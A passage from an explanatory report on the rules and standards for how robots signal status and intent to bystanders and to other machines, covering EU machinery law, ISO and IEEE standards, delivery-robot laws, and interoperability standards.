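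Other rules on signals depend on where the driver is. Section 3.6.1 requires a horn and suitable lights on machines with a driver on board. If a machine is remote-controlled and could hit or crush someone, the manufacturer must either fit it with a means of signalling its movements or protect people in some other way. An autonomous delivery robot has no driver on board and normally no remote driver, so neither rule clearly applies until someone takes control of it remotely.

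One duty to signal does seem to extend to bystanders. Under section 1.7.1.2, an unsupervised machine must give a warning by sound or light if a fault in it could endanger people. Warning devices must be unambiguous and easy to perceive. It is debatable whether a robot with an occasional remote supervisor counts as unsupervised, but the rule's purpose suggests that it should when nobody is watching.

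Under the annex, information and warnings on the machine should preferably be given in symbols rather than words. Symbols help a visitor who doesn't know the local language, but written phrases worked best in the video experiment by Cohen and colleagues. A manufacturer can use both, although any words must be in a language that the member state has determined users easily understand.

### Records for the authorities

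Section 1.2.1 requires self-evolving machines to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and to keep the data for one year. A separate log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale must remain available for five years. These records would provide some of the data for the "ethical black box" that Winfield and Jirotka proposed.

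The record has gaps when used to investigate an accident. If a collision like Mark Chaney's happened in Europe with a robot covered by these rules, the data should show why the safety system stopped the robot. They might not show why the robot steered into the person's path, if the ordinary navigation software predicted where the person would go. Keeping the data for only a year is also a problem if the injuries turn out to be worse than the person first thought.

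Chaney could not demand the data under this clause, because the record is "exclusively" for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. He might have more success in court, because the EU's new product liability directive lets judges order manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Giving accident investigators an explicit right to the record would be simpler.

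### The 2026 amendment

The European Union amended the machinery regulation before it began to apply. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moves machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so that the main technical duties for high-risk AI in machines will come from the machinery regulation. The European Commission must add those duties to Annex III of the machinery regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The wording of point (g) stays the same for now.

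The new duties must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include logs, human oversight and information for deployers, the organisations that use a system. In a hospital, this information would again go to the hospital and not its visitors. The duties must also reflect the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents. These reports could help bystanders more than another message would, because existing accident records contain so little about them. The reports' value will depend on whether they record what the injured person thought the robot was going to do.

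The industrial union federation industriAll Europe warns that taking machinery out of the AI Act's automatic high-risk classification could let some high-impact applications escape strict oversight, just as humanoid robots reach workplaces. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them, but adds that the result depends on the delegated acts, which do not exist yet.

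A second amendment concerns instructions. *Omnibus IV*, by CECE, the European association of construction equipment makers, describes a European Parliament proposal to give professional users safety information only in digital form, while consumers would get it on paper or on the product. Negotiators have since produced a final compromise text, which is listed in the Publications Office of the EU's *Omnibus IV Proposal for a Regulation*. If the proposed rule becomes law, a nurse may have to look up a robot's limits on a screen, which is another reason to print the important ones on the robot.

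### Status lights in industrial standards

Standards are not normally legally binding, but manufacturers often follow them to show that they comply with the law. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, required a clear indication of status, such as whether the power was on, whether there was a fault and whether the robot was in automatic operation. Robots designed for collaborative operation also had to show visually when they were in that mode. These signals help an operator decide whether to approach an arm, but they do not show where it will move next.

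The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has one part on robots and another on their applications and the cells they work in. Robotics and Automation News reported in September 2025 that the United States had adopted both parts as its national standard, R15.06, and that a third part for users of robot cells would follow. The ISO edition includes the separation and force methods of ISO/TS 15066, but it doesn't cover service robots used among the public, so designers of a robot that delivers medicines on a hospital ward will need another source for its signals.

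Schreiter and colleagues complain that standards give designers little guidance on making a robot's messages legible. For status, this is only partly fair. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, gives meanings to the colours of indicator lights:

| Colour | Meaning in IEC 60204-1 | Use on the robot of Schreiter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Emergency or hazardous condition | Error, or blocked by an obstacle |
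| Yellow | Abnormal condition | About to turn left |
| Green | Normal condition | Idle |
| Blue | The operator must act | Not used |
| White | Neutral | Asking for attention |

The green and red signals roughly follow the code. The yellow turn signal follows the convention for cars instead, so a factory worker who knew the code could mistake it for a minor fault. Under the code, a request would be blue. Most participants misread the yellow and white signals, but following the code might not have helped them, because they had probably never heard of it.

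The complaint is much stronger for intent. The standard was written for indicator lights on control panels, so its colour code has no entry for "I am turning left" or "I will wait for you". Designers who want to signal intent borrow signals from cars or invent their own, and a bystander who has learned one company's signals may misread another's.

### Rules for pavements

The machinery regulation only partly covers delivery robots. According to its recitals, it applies to road vehicles that no other EU law covers, but not to the risks of driving on public roads. Where national law counts the pavement as part of the road, national and local rules cover those risks.

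ISO has begun a series on robots in public areas, ISO 4448. The first part, published in 2024, is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. Further planned parts cover how robots should behave around pedestrians, but a city that wants binding rules has to write its own.

Since April 2023, Japan's national road traffic law has allowed small remotely operated delivery robots on pavements at up to 6 km/h. They must give way to pedestrians, carry an identifying sign and have an emergency stop button. The button gives pedestrians a way to stop a moving robot, which the European machinery regulation does not guarantee. Virginia, which in 2017 became the first American state to pass a law on delivery robots, requires them to yield to pedestrians and carry a marker with the owner's name, contact details and an identification number.

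These laws require a robot to show who is responsible for it, but not what it will do next. Instead, they set a fixed rule for who goes first. If every robot always yields, a pedestrian who knows the rule hardly needs to be told "I will wait for you". But many people don't know it, and the pedestrians in Seoul made way for robots anyway. People must learn a legal rule before it can serve as the shared custom that a protocol needs, and they will learn it mainly by seeing robots obey it.

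### Transparency by levels

Winfield, who proposed the ethical black box, also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It has separate transparency scales for users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. Each scale starts at level 0, which means no transparency.

For an ordinary user, level 1 calls for information such as a manual with example situations, and level 2 calls for interactive training material. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something and get a short, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanations to the user.

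The household robot that fetches drinks would need level 3 to answer its owner's question about the pantry. Level 4 would help a nurse who wants to know, before she mops, whether the robot avoids wet floors. Higher levels are not always better, though. They would not help her at the doorway, where a continuous explanation would get in the way. The standard leaves the choice of level to whoever designs, buys or regulates the robot. A hospital could write "level 3 for staff" into a contract, which would be easier to check than the regulation's "comprehensible manner".

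### Humanoids

Because people read meaning into a humanoid's posture, standards for humanoids have more to cover. A group called HRI4Humanoids is preparing one on interaction. In its survey, HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, the group asks experts about seven kinds of behaviour:

- distance from people
- touch
- eye movement and gaze
- pointing
- gestures, posture and facial expressions
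- tone of voice and other sounds
- timing

It aims to produce standard terms and technical specifications for all of them. The work is at an early stage, since the survey also asks whether experts agree with ISO's definition of a humanoid, "a robot with body, head, and limbs, looking and moving like a human".

The list covers the ways people communicate without words. It includes the tone and speed of a voice but not the spoken words, and it has no category for text or lights. Yet in the videos by Cohen and colleagues, text was a much better guide to the robot's next action than body movement, though a human-shaped body may be easier to read than a four-legged one. The group's approach would still help prevent wrong messages. For example, specifying how a humanoid sits down for safety could make the movement look less like cowering or collapse.

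Public bodies have so far concentrated on industry. *How to integrate thousands of humanoid robots in the near future* (2026) is an opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. The opinion's stated aims are to help European companies compete while respecting social, legal and ethical values, and to consider the challenges for workers. These aims do not mention what humanoids should communicate to the people around them, and the committee's opinions are advisory.

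A draft guideline from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them, according to People's Daily's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover terminology, interfaces, testing, applications, safety, ethics and social impact. The ministry took comments on the draft from 25 August to 23 September 2026.

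The report does not mention signals to bystanders, though they could come under safety. One proposal, a unique identifier for each robot, could help bystanders. If people could read it from outside, someone injured by a humanoid could show which machine it was. The timing of the standards may matter as much as their content. The government wants the capacity to deploy about 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, well before the standards are due. Manufacturers may settle on their own signals before the standards arrive, and those would be expensive to change.

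### What robots send one another

Standards for messages between machines are much further along. Three are relevant to shared spaces, and each has a different purpose.

VDA 5050, a standard from the German car and machine-building industries, governs messages between fleet-control software and driverless vehicles. The software sends each vehicle a route as a series of points. The vehicle may drive only the part the software has released, called the base, while the rest, called the horizon, can still change. Designers of signals for people could use the same division. A robot that projected only the released part of its route onto the floor would rarely have to withdraw what it had shown.

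The MassRobotics standard lets robots from different makers report what they are doing. The American robotics organisation MassRobotics released it in May 2021, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *MassRobotics Publishes World’s First Open Source Autonomous Mobile Robot Interoperability Standards* (2021). Innovate Energy Now's *New Robot Interoperability Standards* explains that it does not send robots instructions but supplies information for decisions. A robot following it sends a status report with these main fields:

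| Field | What it could tell the nurse at the doorway |
|---|---|
| Robot's identifier and the time | Nothing she needs |
| Operational state, such as navigating, idle or waiting for a person | Whether the robot is about to move, or needs somebody |
| Location and velocity | Little that she cannot see, unless the robot is behind a wall |
| Destinations | Whether it is coming into this ward |
| Path for about the next ten seconds | Which side it will pass on |
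| Battery charge, remaining running time and spare load | Nothing she needs |
| Error codes | That it is stuck, if someone translates the code |

The robot already sends its destination and path, which are much of what a bystander might want to know, but it sends them to other machines. The report also contains almost nothing about people. The state "waiting for a person" shows that the robot needs somebody, but the report has no field for whether it has detected the nurse or will let her go first. The state message in version 2 of VDA 5050 has a field for whether something has entered the vehicle's protective zone, but that field doesn't distinguish the nurse from a cardboard box.

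ISO (2026) published the first international standard of this kind, ISO 21423, on 14 October 2026. It specifies how industrial mobile robots communicate with one another, with fleet managers and with equipment such as lifts, alarms and automatic doors. It assumes a workplace of working-age adults where the public has no access or is unlikely to be present. It excludes medical uses, consumer uses and public roads, and contains no requirements on safety or navigation. A hospital could still use its message formats, but could not cite the standard as evidence that a robot is safe near patients.

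Adoption is uncertain too. Le Fil Robotique's *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (2026) notes that the announcement of the standard mentioned neither a certification scheme nor a timetable for manufacturers to adopt it.

In TechNewsWorld's *Robotics Framework Aims to Prevent Conflicts in Shared Spaces*, Andrew Singletary, head of the robot safety company 3Laws, describes a framework that would go further. He is developing it in a working group with Daniel Theobald, who created the MassRobotics standard. Robots would share their location, speed, direction, health and availability for tasks, and signal what they are trying to do. The group is defining a common vocabulary of tasks so that robots can signal this without companies having to reveal how their software works.

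In Singletary's example, a robot with an arm is working in a pharmaceutical plant when a second robot needs to pass. The second robot sends its intended path, and the first replies that it will move shortly or that it is staying, in which case the second takes another route. The reply serves as an acknowledgement, which is very hard to get from a person, but a nurse standing in the same place would not receive either robot's message.

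TechNewsWorld connects the framework with ISO 21423 and describes uses up to the scale of a city, but the published standard covers neither cities nor safety. The framework is also voluntary. Singletary acknowledges that robots now work around untrained bystanders, and he expects the framework to protect them indirectly. A robot that detects a person could send that information to another robot that cannot see them.

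This could help at a blind corner, but the information goes out of date quickly. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the message is half a second old, she may be 0.8 metres from the reported position. The receiving robot can safely use such a message to slow down, but it should not treat a missing message, or a missing radio tag, as proof that the corridor is empty.

None of these standards requires machines to pass their messages on to people, though it would often be easy. An automatic door that receives a signal that a robot is arriving could light a lamp on the other side to alert a nurse who cannot yet see the robot. She would need to know what the lamp meant, and no standard defines its meaning.

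### Who must receive what

The binding rules in this table that require a signal to bystanders cover faults, reversing and the robot's identity. The European clauses apply from 20 January 2027.

| Source | Content | Addressee | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery regulation, 1.1.6(g) | Planned actions, such as what and why | Operators | Binding where relevant, for self-evolving machines |
| Machinery regulation, 1.2.2 and 3.3.1 | Warning before a mobile machine reverses, if nobody can check the danger zone and the controls cannot prevent the start | Anyone in the danger zone | Binding |
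| Machinery regulation, 1.3.7 | No particular message, but less stress and no dangerous contact | Anyone sharing the space | Binding |
| Machinery regulation, 1.7.1.2 | Warning of a dangerous fault in an unsupervised machine | Anyone in danger | Binding |
| Machinery regulation, 3.2.4 | Complete and accurate view of the machine, with alerts | Remote supervisor | Binding where relevant, for autonomous mobile machines |
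| Machinery regulation, 1.2.1 | One year's record of safety decisions | National authorities, on request | Binding for self-evolving machines |
| Japanese road traffic law | Identifying sign | Pedestrians and police | Binding in Japan |
| Virginia's delivery robot law | Owner's name, contact details and robot's number | Anyone nearby | Binding in Virginia |
| ISO 10218, 2011 edition | Power, faults, automatic and collaborative operation | Workers at the robot | Voluntary, replaced in 2025 |
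| IEEE 7001 | Information and explanations, by level | Five audiences, including bystanders | Voluntary |
| VDA 5050 | Routes, vehicle state and faults | Vehicles and fleet software | Voluntary |
| MassRobotics standard | State, position, destination and path | Other robots and fleet software | Voluntary |
| ISO 21423 | Data for working together | Robots, fleet managers, doors and lifts | Voluntary |
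| HRI4Humanoids | Gaze, gesture, distance, sound and timing | People near humanoids | In preparation |
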